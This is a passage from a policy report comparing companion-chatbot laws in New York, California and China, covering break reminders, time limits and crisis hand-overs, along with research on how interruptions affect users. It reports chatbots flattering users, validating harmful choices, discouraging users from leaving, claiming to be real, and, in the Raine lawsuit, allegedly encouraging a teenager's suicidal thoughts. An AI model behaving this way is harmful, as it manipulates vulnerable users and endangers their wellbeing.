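| New York, Article 47 | Start of use (at most once a day), then at least every three hours | All users | Notice that the user is not communicating with a human | In force since 5 November 2025 |
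| New York, S. 9051-B | None based on time | Under 18 | Ban on twelve "unsafe" features | From 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 243 | At least every three hours | Users the company knows are under 18 | Reminder to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | 1 January 2026 until SB 1119 takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 1119 | One hour continuously, or two hours in a day | Under 18, and everyone if the company doesn't determine ages | Use stops unless a parent has changed the limit | From 1 July 2027 |
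| China, Article 18 | Every two hours of continuous use | Apparently all users | Reminder to watch the time | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| China, Article 19 | The user asks to leave | All users | Service stops promptly | In force since 15 July 2026 |

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve American states with companion bot laws by September 2026. Nine of these laws take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to AI, and some require companies to repeat this during long conversations.

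### New York's notice and its new law on minors

Under the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), New York's three-hour notice only has to state that the user is not communicating with a human and does not have to suggest a break. The governor's office nevertheless described it as a way to "interrupt extended use", in a statement that Flack Broadcasting republished as *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*.

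In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, Assemblymember Alex Bores argued that people know they are talking to AI but start to treat it as human, and that the notice interrupts the process of becoming attached. The notice is therefore supposed to remind people that they are talking to AI and to break their concentration. The research on companions and stories described earlier offers little support for the reminder. Breaking people's concentration may work, but a notice with any wording could do that.

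The law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 restricts chatbot features and has no time-based rules. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bans twelve features in chatbots for minors, including flattery, claims to have human emotions, and unprompted questions about the user's feelings that go beyond a direct reply. Companies can offer these features only to users they have determined to be adults, and the state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation.

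One of the twelve bans limits the chatbot's memory. It may not use what a minor told it about their health, wellbeing or personal life more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. If a 17-year-old complained about a boyfriend on Tuesday night, the chatbot could not draw on those complaints on Wednesday evening. The ban acts on the model rather than the person, and in Shnaidman's experiment, removing the old text was the only method that always worked. But the chatbot could still use all of Tuesday's conversation on Tuesday night, when the 17-year-old might be about to send a message. The law also doesn't define a session, so a company could decide how long a gap must last before the chatbot has to disregard what came earlier.

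### California's two laws and the gap between them

For the first six months of 2027, two California laws, SB 243 and SB 1119, will apparently require neither a break reminder nor a time limit for children. SB 243 requires a break reminder every three hours for users a company knows are minors. SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, deletes that rule when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its own time limits and usage reminders don't start until 1 July. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) confirms the dates and the repeal. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), doesn't keep the old reminder in force in the meantime. Companies may keep their reminders anyway, and New York's notice will still apply to users there.

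The gap is probably an accident. TechNet, a technology industry group, had complained that companies would have to follow two overlapping sets of rules on notices, and the committee's analysis suggested that the bill's author make them consistent. Deleting the older rule removed the overlap, but the deletion takes effect six months before the replacement does.

From July, a child will be able to spend at most one hour in "a single continuous usage session" and two hours a day in total. Only a parent with an account linked to the child's can change these limits.

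The one-hour limit may be weaker than it looks, because the law doesn't define a continuous session or set a minimum pause before the next one. A company could let a child start again after five minutes, which would make the limit a five-minute forced break. In the Norwegian gambling trial, half of the waits after a five-minute break lasted less than two minutes. The daily limit is firmer because a pause doesn't reset it. But it counts only time spent on one company's chatbots, so a child who has used up the two hours can move to another company's.

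According to the committee's summary, an earlier version limited a "single conversation" to one hour, which a child might have avoided by opening a new chat. The final version improves on this by referring to a session of use, which can include several chats.

Some adults may also run into these limits. A company that lets children use its chatbot must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. If it does the latter, it must also stop an adult after an hour unless it has actual knowledge that they are not a child.

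By default, SB 1119 also bars the chatbot from sending push notifications and from carrying memories of past conversations into new ones, though it allows such memories under certain conditions for children aged 16 and over. Companies must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from praising a child excessively, showing romantic interest, discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often. The rule on breaks covers many of the manipulative farewells described earlier, such as telling a child who is going to bed that they are leaving too soon.

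### China's reminders and right to leave

China's measures cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants, educational services and question-answering tools that don't involve this kind of interaction. The measures would therefore apply when the person in the example uses a companion app, but perhaps not when that person uses a general assistant.

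Lawyers disagree about whom the two-hour reminder is for. When a company finds that a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, Article 18 requires it to remind that person, with a pop-up or something similar, that the content comes from AI. A separate sentence requires a reminder to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. In the full Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), that sentence doesn't mention dependence, so it appears to cover all users. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) instead treats both reminders as duties towards users who show signs of dependence.

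The narrower reading may come from the two sentences sharing a paragraph, but the broader one fits the wording better. A company could follow the broader rule by using a timer to remind every user, but to follow the narrower one it would first have to recognise that a user was dependent.

Article 19 requires companies to give users a convenient way to leave. When a user asks to stop, by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the company must end the service promptly and must not delay them by continuing the conversation. It is less clear whether this applies when someone just writes "I should really get some sleep". A person would take that as a goodbye, but a company might argue that it was not a request to exit.

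Article 8 comes closest to protecting deliberation. It prohibits companies from using psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their legitimate interests. A chatbot that pushed someone to leave their partner might break this rule well before a break reminder was due. The rule would be much harder to enforce than a reminder requirement, because somebody would have to judge whether the decision was unreasonable and whether the chatbot had caused it.

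For minors, the measures ban virtual partners and family members. Companies must also provide a special mode with options for time limits and regular reminders of reality, but the measures don't set the number of hours.

What the person saw during their three-hour evening would depend heavily on where they live. Suppose they start at ten on a service that all these laws cover. In New York, a notice that the chatbot isn't human would appear at ten, if they hadn't already seen one that day, and again at one. In China, a reminder about the time would appear at midnight. In California, nothing would happen if the company knew they were an adult, but from July 2027 the conversation would stop at eleven if the company treated every user as a child. The reminder in China and the stop in California would probably come before the person finished the message to their partner, while New York's second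 notice would appear at about the time it was ready to send.

### The Raine case and the argument for limits

Legislators named SB 1119 "Adam's Law" after 16-year-old Adam Raine. His parents' lawsuit led OpenAI to acknowledge that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The Raines allege that over several months in 2025, ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking help from his family and advised him on methods. In Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*, they called the law a "serious and much needed step forward". The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4.

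Time limits address only part of what the Raines describe. Their complaint concerns what the chatbot wrote over several months, and a child who talks to one for two hours a day can still exchange thousands of messages over those months. The law's crisis rules address the danger more directly. When a company determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked, unless that would put the child at risk, or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Time limits may still help if safeguards do weaken as a conversation gets longer.

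Supporters also argue that chatbots hold children's attention by design, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said they "are designed to create dependency" in a statement released by Assemblymember Wicks (2026). The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, argued for strict default privacy settings because parents can't realistically keep up with every new control. It reasoned that a setting that is already on protects children whose parents never look for it. The same reasoning applies to time limits. TikTok's default prompt hardly reduced use, but teenagers could get past it themselves, whereas only a parent can change California's limit.

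The time limits are also a compromise, because they let children use chatbots but reduce how much they use them. In 2025, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill because it might have led to "a total ban" on minors using companion chatbots. The bill would have kept companies from offering minors any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harms.

### Where one, two and three hours came from

The three-hour figure dates back to at least March 2025, when it appeared in the New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025). That bill prescribed the exact words of the notice, in bold capitals at least 16 points high, including the statement that the AI companion "is unable to feel human emotion". New York's final law dropped the fixed wording and kept the three hours. California's SB 243 then required a notice "at least every three hours for continuing companion chatbot interactions". The wording is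 so close to New York's that one state probably borrowed from the other, or both from a common source. The New York bill contains no reason for choosing three hours.

California's legislators had evidence suggesting that three hours was a long time to wait for a reminder. An analysis of SB 243 for the Legislature reported that Character.AI's average user spent about two hours a day on the service. Someone who spent all of that time in one sitting would stop an hour before the first reminder. The figure is an average for all users, so it doesn't show how many children ever reached three hours without a long break.

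The one-hour and two-hour limits are harder to trace. SB 1119 builds on a ballot measure that OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed early in 2026 and then put on hold, but the committee doesn't mention time limits in its description of that measure. Two hours matches the reported average daily use of Character.AI, though that may be a coincidence. An average also doesn't show how much use is safe.

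The committee's 26-page analysis cites a good deal of research but no evidence for either number. Its strongest evidence concerns flattery. A 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science* found that AI models validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. Even one conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and more convinced they were right.

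That finding closely matches the example, and it supports the rules on what chatbots write much more strongly than it supports the rules on time. If a single conversation is enough to make someone less willing to make up with their partner, the harm may happen well within the first hour. A time limit would still protect them from hearing the same thing for two more hours, but the study doesn't show how much worse that would be.

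China's measures don't explain their two-hour interval either. They require safety assessments for new services and for those with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. In these assessments, companies must report how long people use their services. Regulators could use those reports to check whether people stop after a reminder.

### What critics object to

TechNet objects mainly that the time limits treat all chatbots alike. California's definition of a companion chatbot is broad enough to include general assistants, so a 17-year-old using one for school work could be cut off in the middle of an essay. A parent can raise the limit only after linking an account, and the teenagers who most need help with homework may not have a parent who will do that.

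TechNet would rather have each company set limits based on the risks of its own product. That could produce better limits, since a homework assistant and a role-play app probably need different ones. But it relies on companies to look for problems when fixing them might reduce use of their products, and TikTok's documents suggest that companies may have other priorities.

The group also pointed out that nobody had collected evidence on whether SB 243 was working. Its rules had been in force for only six months when the committee met. California is now replacing the three-hour reminder after one year without knowing whether it led any child to take a break. The new limits may still be right, and legislators who believe that children are in danger have a reason not to wait for a trial. But they could have required companies to compare two versions of the reminder while it was in force.

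A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that each missed "periodic" notice would count as a separate violation under the June version of the bill. The final law allows penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Companies unsure how often "periodically" is may show notices more often than they think useful, and children may learn to dismiss them. The coalition also objected that the rule against discouraging breaks doesn't distinguish manipulation from ordinary conversation. For example, a maths tutor that suggests finishing one last problem is technically discouraging a break.

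Critics won some changes. The final law replaced a disputed ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies with a ban on praise out of proportion to the context, and it requires independent audits every two years instead of every year. It kept the one-hour and two-hour limits.

In New York, most objections concerned the new law's scope. The Business Council of New York State argued that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of the law's twelve categories are broad or undefined, leaving it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The same report, ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), quotes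 the head of Common Sense Media calling the law the strongest of its kind in the country. Both could be right, because broad wording makes a law both strong and hard to apply.

### When results might appear

California's new law will eventually produce some evidence. By January 2028, companies must test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. Companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue must have an independent audit by January 2029, and smaller ones have until 2032. The auditor's report must include any testing of whether the company's protective measures work.

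The full audit reports will be confidential, and companies have to publish only a high-level summary. The law doesn't specify how to judge whether a limit works. A company might count how many children stopped when the hour was up, but nearly all of them would, because the limit doesn't let them continue. It would be more useful to know how soon they came back, whether they went to another chatbot, and whether they slept more. The first summaries are due about a year and a half after the limits take effect.

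## Can an interruption hurt the person it is meant to protect?

An interruption may do harm as well as fail to help. Reminders that a chatbot isn't human could upset lonely people, and a lock-out could cut someone off during a crisis. Users have described grief after a companion chatbot's replies became distant, and people who resent a limit may ignore it or move to another chatbot. The evidence for these harms is uneven, and almost none of it comes from tests of interruptions. Even a harmless interruption makes a decision for the user, and whether that is acceptable depends on who set the interruption and for whom.

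### Telling people that the chatbot isn't human

In February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo published an opinion paper criticising laws that require chatbots to remind users they aren't human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the paper. They argue that people who seek out a companion chatbot already know it isn't human, but this doesn't stop them from becoming attached. Many confide in it because they expect a machine not to judge or tease them. Confiding strengthens attachment, so a reminder could increase the dependence that lawmakers want to prevent. It could also make isolated people feel more alone.

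Researchers have studied parts of this argument. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of 202 people and 30 interviews with heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika. It found that people became deeply attached to the chatbots while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) found that people who disclosed more deeply also tended to see the AI as non-human and to feel that it followed their train of thought. This is a correlation, and people who had already confided a lot may have rated the AI as more understanding afterwards.

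Some users do feel sad knowing that they are talking to an AI. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) had no one else to vent to and felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI." *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a study of posts by Character.AI users, describes a chatbot that claimed to be real. Its claims made a user want this to be true, so knowing that it wasn't became painful.

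The claim that a reminder can cause harm is an inference from these findings, because none of the studies measured how people felt or what they confided after seeing one. In an interview reported in *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo says there is no clear evidence that reminders prevent attachment, and that researchers urgently need to study how to word and time them.

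The most serious claim is that a reminder might lead someone to think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot in its own reality. It is based on a final message from one young person who died, and on a phrase about moving to other realities that two teenagers wrote in their notebooks. Campos-Castillo acknowledges that outside stress may have caused both the chatbot use and the interest in other realities. The deaths are a reason to test reminders carefully, but the evidence doesn't show that a reminder contributed to any of them.

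There is also a tension within the argument. If users already know that the chatbot isn't human, a reminder gives them no new information, so it's unclear why it would lead them to confide more. The claim about distress avoids this problem because a familiar fact can still hurt, as when a widower has to write his late wife's name on a form.

Supporters of reminders could answer that some people do lose sight of what they are talking to. In many of the conversations that Moore and colleagues analysed, the chatbot claimed to be conscious. But someone who believes a chatbot is conscious can accept that it isn't human and still believe it is conscious. Changing when reminders appear is a better answer. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders may do less harm in less emotional conversations, and a notice at the start of a session reaches people before they have confided anything.

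None of this is evidence against ordinary break reminders. A message like "You've been chatting for three hours" gives the time without mentioning that the companion is an AI. California's current notice for minors combines a break reminder with a statement that the chatbot is not human, so it would be hard to tell, even from a good study of that notice, which part had helped or hurt.

### Cutting someone off in a crisis

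Suppose that, two minutes before a lock-out at one o'clock, the person deciding whether to leave their partner writes that they no longer want to be alive. If only a timer controls the lock-out, it would still begin on schedule.

The 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline is the US national crisis line, reached by phone, text or chat. Its *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) allows counsellors to send emergency services without a person's consent only as a last resort. An attempt must already be in progress, or the person must be at imminent risk and still unwilling or unable to keep themselves safe after the counsellor has tried to agree on something less drastic.

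The line's nearest equivalent to a lock-out is its procedure for ending contact with someone who is abusive, and even that includes questions and options that a countdown doesn't provide. According to *Responding to Abusive Behavior During 988 Conversations*, the counsellor should ask directly about any emergency, including thoughts of suicide, and explain what the line can offer, such as a referral or a visit from a mobile crisis team. They should also tell the person that they are ending the contact and why.

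Contact can also continue after that. 988 Lifeline (2025) requires its centres to follow up with people who confirm having suicidal thoughts now or in the past 24 hours. Megan Stone, a manager at the line, is quoted in Crisis Now as saying that the situation behind a crisis usually hasn't gone away by the next day, and that a later call shows the person that someone still cares.

In a hand-over, someone else takes responsibility for the person before the original conversation ends. The chatbot would ask whether the person is in danger now, offer to connect them to a counsellor, and keep the conversation open until the counsellor answers. Displaying a phone number and then locking the chat is closer to a lock-out, because it leaves the hardest step, making the call, to someone who may be least able to take it.

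But letting the conversation continue also carries risks. In *DelusionEval*, models failed to discourage self-harm more often when they had a long conversation history, so the chatbot may be least reliable when the person most needs it. A sensible rule would suspend the timer when there are signs of danger and transfer the conversation to a safer model, then to a human if possible. This depends on software recognising those signs, and the software will miss some.

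The crisis line's rules reflect professional practice and were written for human counsellors. They don't show how often a chatbot lock-out would hurt anyone. Many people who get cut off will be in no danger but will be partway through saying something difficult, perhaps for the first time. For them, a few minutes' warning and a chance to finish and save what they were writing would probably remove most of the harm.

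### When a companion turns cold

The largest body of evidence on hurt feelings concerns changes to the chatbot itself. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Chatbots that had returned users' advances the day before now answered "let's change the subject". A circuit breaker that redirects a conversation might give much the same reply.

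De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared 3,072 Reddit posts from before the update with 9,721 from after it. Negative posts rose from about 25% of the daily total to 38%. There was no such rise at the same time the year before, or after a different Replika update. Posts mentioning mental health problems, in terms such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63, a fivefold increase as a share of all posts, though still fewer than one post in 150.

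Forum posts can't show how Replika users in general felt. Daily posts quadrupled after the change, and people who were upset had more reason to write than people who hadn't noticed or didn't mind. The researchers also read 100 of the posts their software had labelled as sad. Only 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to losing their Replika.

An experiment by De Freitas and colleagues gives better evidence of cause, though about an imagined event. They asked 320 users of companion apps to picture an update after which their companion either stayed the same or became cold and rejected them. On a 100-point scale, expected mourning averaged 8 for the unchanged companion and 51 for the cold one. When the company also offered a way back to the original, mourning for the cold companion fell to 39. The same offer raised mourning for the unchanged companion from 8 to 16, perhaps because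 an offer meant to reassure people made them suspect that something had changed.

In August 2025, users protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and one user regretted not getting "a chance to say goodbye". But the posts came from only 381 accounts, were all in English, and covered nine days. Lai also notes that people write such posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or anger.

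Users may also be wrong about what has changed. Many described GPT-4o's successors as cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared generations of GPT models and concluded that empathy had not changed. Someone can feel rejected by a model that is no less warm than before, so a designer who relied only on forum posts might fix the wrong thing.

How people understand a loss seems to affect how they cope with it. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, closely read about 800 posts from five Reddit communities. Grief was strongest among people who gave their companion a name and wrote about it as they would about a person. Those who thought the loss could be reversed often got stuck trying to reverse it. One person kept loading archived conversations into new chats, watched the companion fail again, and called this a "cyclical sequence of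 pain".

People who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure, although ending it could still hurt. A married man had spent more and more time role-playing a prince with a loyal female knight, and deleted the app for the sake of his wife and children. He wrote that he felt empty, even though he knew she was "just lines of code". Grief like his doesn't mean the decision was wrong, whether the user or a company made it.

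The best reply to this line of evidence is that a break leaves the companion's personality unchanged. After fifteen minutes or a night, the companion is still there and still remembers the user. A break of known length may therefore cause little of this grief, particularly if the interface announces it and the companion doesn't seem to be sending the person away.

However, any ending may bring some sadness. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) asked people every week how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Their sadness rose by about two percentage points a week over a month, and more steeply when the AI behaved as though it wanted a relationship. A forced break may hurt more after months of use than in a short trial.

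The reply also doesn't cover interruptions that act on the model. In Shnaidman's experiment, removing the old text was the most reliable way to stop a user's earlier pressure from influencing a model. Removing it could also make someone attached to an AI companion feel that the companion had forgotten them. A summary that keeps the shared history and drops the distortions might avoid both problems, but nobody has yet shown that users would accept one.

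### Resistance, worn-out warnings and other chatbots

Reactance is easiest to see in the protest over GPT-4o. In Lai's sample, about 15% of posts that mentioned no loss of choice, or only hinted at one, made demands about users' rights, compared with 52% of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed". Expressions of grief did not rise in the same way, so people seemed to object to how OpenAI had made the change as well as to what they had lost. But 31 posts is a very small group, and people who already think in terms of rights are more likely to write "forced".

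*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which covers roughly 57,000 posts from the same movement, finds that users also discussed how much notice they got and how quickly OpenAI retired the model. A company that introduces a session limit could at least announce it in advance and explain it.

Companies can also undo a safeguard when users protest. After users complained, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days, and Replika restored erotic role-play to its earlier users after seven weeks.

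Still, pressure doesn't always provoke resistance. Open persuasion worked in the trial by Chopra and colleagues, where people had agreed to the conversation.

Habituation does harm that is harder to notice. Cranor warned that people who have dismissed many pointless notices may dismiss the one that matters. The obvious remedy is to show fewer reminders and time them better, but a company can't tell which ones are pointless unless it measures what people do after seeing them.

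People who dislike a limit can also move to another service. A user quoted by Poonsiriwong and colleagues had moved a companion to the app Kindroid, writing, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid". Users like this one carry over character descriptions and saved chats, and the new service may have weaker safeguards. But Lai found few accounts of people moving elsewhere, because many thought their companion could exist only in GPT-4o. Both findings may be right for different users. None of the studies measured how many people switch after a limit or whether the service they switch to is worse.

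Switching chatbots is also much easier than switching gambling sites was for the players in Norway. This is an argument for rules that apply to every service, because otherwise a careful company could lose its most vulnerable users to a careless one.

### Choosing to be absorbed

Adults may value absorption for its own sake or for the relief it gives them from something else. People read novels until three in the morning, and nobody suggests that books should have time limits. A user quoted in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) wrote that chatbots ease their loneliness and "make it easier to get through each day". An imposed limit takes something good away from that person, who may reasonably resent a stranger's view of how they should spend an evening.

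In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) found that people posting in two Reddit communities about the dangers of AI and chatbot addiction often object to being treated as irrational, even while they describe their own distress. One might expect the most support for limits in these communities.

The comparison with novels is imperfect because a novel ends and doesn't change when the reader wants to stop, while a companion app can respond to a goodbye with a reason to stay. The argument from free choice is therefore weaker the more a chatbot discourages people from leaving.

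The same person may also want different things at different times. Another user quoted in *The Rise of AI Companions* called chatbots an unhealthy way of coping with loneliness and wrote, "I get so attached that I spend hours talking to them." This person might welcome a limit in the morning and try to get around it at night. Respecting their freedom could then mean helping them keep to what they had calmly decided earlier.

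A conversation that feels good tonight may also fail to help over a month. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on an experiment with more than 12,000 French adults. Over four weeks, talking to a chatbot could make people feel better about the conversation but lonelier. Guingrich and Graziano found no reliable effect on loneliness in a smaller trial, so any increase in loneliness may depend on the chatbot or how people use it. People who knew about this risk could weigh it for themselves.

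### What a trial of chosen and assigned support adds

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, published in August 2026, reports experiments on how much it matters that people choose AI support for themselves. In two of them, people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. The main analysis covers 944 people.

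In one trial, people who had asked for an AI and got one rated the conversation as more empathetic, enjoyable and satisfying than people who talked to a stranger did. Those who had wanted a human but got an AI were somewhat more satisfied than people who talked to a stranger, but they generally didn't find the conversation more empathetic or enjoyable. A language model rated the AI's messages as equally empathetic in both groups, so the difference seems to lie in how people received the support. A limit that someone chooses might likewise feel different from an identical one that a company imposes, though the trial didn't test limits.

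The conversation also changed people's preference between an AI and a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The effect appeared even among people who had originally asked for a human.

In the 28-day study with OpenAI, the share of people who said they would discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who said they would turn to a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Stated preferences barely changed among people assigned non-personal topics. The researchers did not track whom people actually turned to.

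These results make it harder to rely on people's considered wishes. Twenty evenings of confiding in a chatbot partly shape a person's wish to continue, but they don't necessarily distort it. People who talked to the AI found it more supportive than they had expected, and some had probably just learned something about it. Asking people what they want before they start using a companion, and again every few weeks, would at least show whether their wishes are changing in a way they like.

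In the trial, people who wanted an AI but got a stranger enjoyed the conversation less, so a hand-over to a human may be unwelcome at first. But people who talked to a stranger found them much less judgmental than they had expected. The strangers were untrained, and a crisis counsellor might make a better impression.

### Who sets the limit

Limits that people set for themselves are the easiest to defend, and some evidence supports them. Students in a virtual casino mostly kept to their own spending limits when a pop-up reminded them, and volunteers who agreed to 30 minutes of social media a day cut their use sharply. It is harder to decide how firm the limits should be. People may cancel a limit at one in the morning, just when they need it, if doing so takes only a click. But a limit they can't cancel at all may stop them when they have good reason to continue. A company could let people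 tighten a limit immediately but make them wait until the next day to loosen it, with an exception for emergencies.

People who don't expect a problem won't set a limit. An adjustable default limit covers them too, and adults who dislike it can turn it off. It is a reasonable choice for a general service as long as the setting is easy to find and the company explains why the limit exists. But the people who most want to continue are probably the quickest to change it.

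Imposed limits are the hardest measure to justify for adults, because they override people who have thought about their use and are happy with it. They are easiest to justify when someone can't currently judge their own situation, as in a delusional spiral. But a daily cap restricts everyone in order to reach those few people. Interrupting only conversations that show signs of a spiral would affect far fewer others.

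A limit that only a parent can change is much easier to defend for a child than for an adult. Parents already decide when younger children go to bed, and a ten-year-old has had little chance to form a considered view of how companion apps affect them. The argument weakens with age, since a 17-year-old has almost as strong a claim to privacy and choice as an 18-year-old. Letting teenagers help set the limit might make them less eager to get around it.

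A limit set for a good reason can still do harm, depending on how it is imposed. Character.AI first capped under-18s' open-ended chats at two hours a day while phasing in a ban, according to Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026). Poonsiriwong and colleagues support the ban but report that several users described it as "absolute hell". Children may have fewer other people to turn to than adults, so being cut off in a crisis is at least as dangerous for them.

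Namvarpour and colleagues suggest designs that would make endings easier for teenagers, such as clear ways to delete memories or reset the relationship, and a companion that never shows jealousy or distress when someone leaves. Unlike a time limit, these changes would let a teenager practise stopping by choice.

### Which interruptions each harm counts against

The possible harms point to different designs, so none of them is an argument against interruptions in general.

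| Possible harm | Counts most against | Counts least against |
|---|---|---|
| Distress at a reminder that the chatbot isn't human | "Not human" notices during emotional conversations | Break reminders that mention only the time |
| Being cut off in a crisis | Forced breaks and session limits that run on a clock alone | Reminders people can dismiss, and circuit breakers that connect them to a human |
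| Feeling rejected or bereaved | Circuit breakers and pacing changes that make a companion seem cold, and resets that erase its memory | Breaks of known length, announced by the interface |
| Reactance and moving elsewhere | Imposed limits that arrive without notice or reasons | Limits people set for themselves |
| Habituation | Frequent reminders on a fixed schedule | Rare reminders with an accurate reason |

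If a session limit lifts whenever someone mentions suicide, users may learn that mentioning it keeps their AI companion talking, and a lonely teenager could start doing so every night. Handing the user over to a counsellor makes this less likely, because mentioning suicide no longer brings more time with the companion. Some people would still raise false alarms, but a teenager who does that every night probably needs to talk to someone anyway.

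## How could the effects be measured?

Break reminders could make people stop sooner and feel less absorbed without reducing the number of decisions they regret. Researchers therefore need to measure each step between a reminder and a better decision separately. In the most informative trial, they would randomly assign people to groups at the point that triggers a reminder, have one group wait just as long with nothing to reflect on, and ask everyone about their decision weeks later. The trial would need about 5,600 people in each group to detect a modest benefit. Testing chatbots without human participants is much cheaper, but can show only whether the replies improve.

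### Absorption

Psychologists often study attention with probes. *How few and far between?* describes the usual method, which is to interrupt people during a task and ask whether they had just been focused on it or thinking about something else. A trial of chatbot breaks would need a different question. Mind-wandering probes are meant to detect attention that has drifted from a dull task, but someone who has spent three hours writing to a chatbot about their partner may be unable to think about anything else. It might work better to ask how aware they were of the time and the room around them.

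Interrupting a conversation to ask how absorbed someone is may reduce their absorption. The evidence is mixed. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* describes three experiments that varied how often people were asked about their mind-wandering. In two, people reported less mind-wandering when they were asked more often, and in the third the frequency made no difference.

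Even expecting a probe can change what people do. Safati and Smilek (2026), in *The Effects of Anticipating Metacognitive Judgments about Mind-Wandering*, asked students to press a key in time with a metronome and interrupted them 18 times to ask about their attention. Some students could see a progress bar with red lines marking when each probe would come. They reported less mind-wandering than the others, but their timing got worse as a probe approached. Safati and Smilek think the students had begun to monitor their own attention, which left less of it for the task. A chatbot user who knew when a question was coming might similarly start to withdraw from the conversation shortly before it.

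Researchers could reduce the problem by probing each person only once, at an unpredictable moment. If they probed 1,000 people at different points between ten minutes and three hours, they could still plot how absorption changes over a session. They could also leave some people unprobed, with and without break reminders, to measure the probe's own effect.

Time estimates are less disruptive, because researchers can ask for them after the conversation. They divide the estimate by the true duration, so someone who chats for 180 minutes and guesses 120 has a ratio of 0.67. Research on video games suggests that a low ratio may not reliably indicate absorption. In *An Ecological Approach to Prospective and Retrospective Timing of Long Durations*, gamers estimated the length of sessions that lasted 12, 35 or 58 minutes. They mostly guessed too high, although the researchers had expected them to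 guess too low. For the two longer sessions, the ratio was about 1.2 among players who knew they would have to estimate the time and 0.95 among those who didn't, according to *Prospective and Retrospective Time Estimates of Children*.

*Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting hours spread over multiple days* suggests that gamers may know time seems to pass quickly when they play and adjust their guesses upwards. The paper also cites a study of about 24,500 people, who tended to overestimate intervals shorter than 15 minutes and underestimate longer ones. Underestimating the length of a three-hour chat may therefore be normal, and researchers would need to compare those estimates with estimates made after three hours of something less absorbing. They can also surprise each person with the question only once. Anyone who has seen a reminder that mentions three hours can't give a useful estimate,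 because they have already been told the answer.

### Pausing

Chat logs are better suited to measuring pauses, but researchers have to decide what counts as one. During a four-minute gap between messages, the user could be in the kitchen or typing a long message. One reasonable definition is ten minutes without typing or sending anything.

Researchers also have to decide how soon after a reminder a pause must begin to count as a response to it. The designers of HeartSteps, an app that suggests short walks, had to make a similar choice about how long to count steps after each suggestion. Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, explain that 5 or even 15 minutes might not have given people time to act, while over an hour other activity could have hidden the effect of a short walk. The team chose 30 minutes. For a chatbot, a one-minute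 limit would miss people who finish their thought before they stop, and by two hours nearly everyone will have stopped anyway.

Researchers should measure return times from when the interruption appears, or would have appeared, in every group. Otherwise they would credit a lock-out with time when nobody could use the chatbot, as happened with the British gambling rule. They should also report the share of people still away after five minutes, after an hour and at eight the next morning. People who never come back have no return time, and an average that leaves them out would make the most effective breaks look worse than they are.

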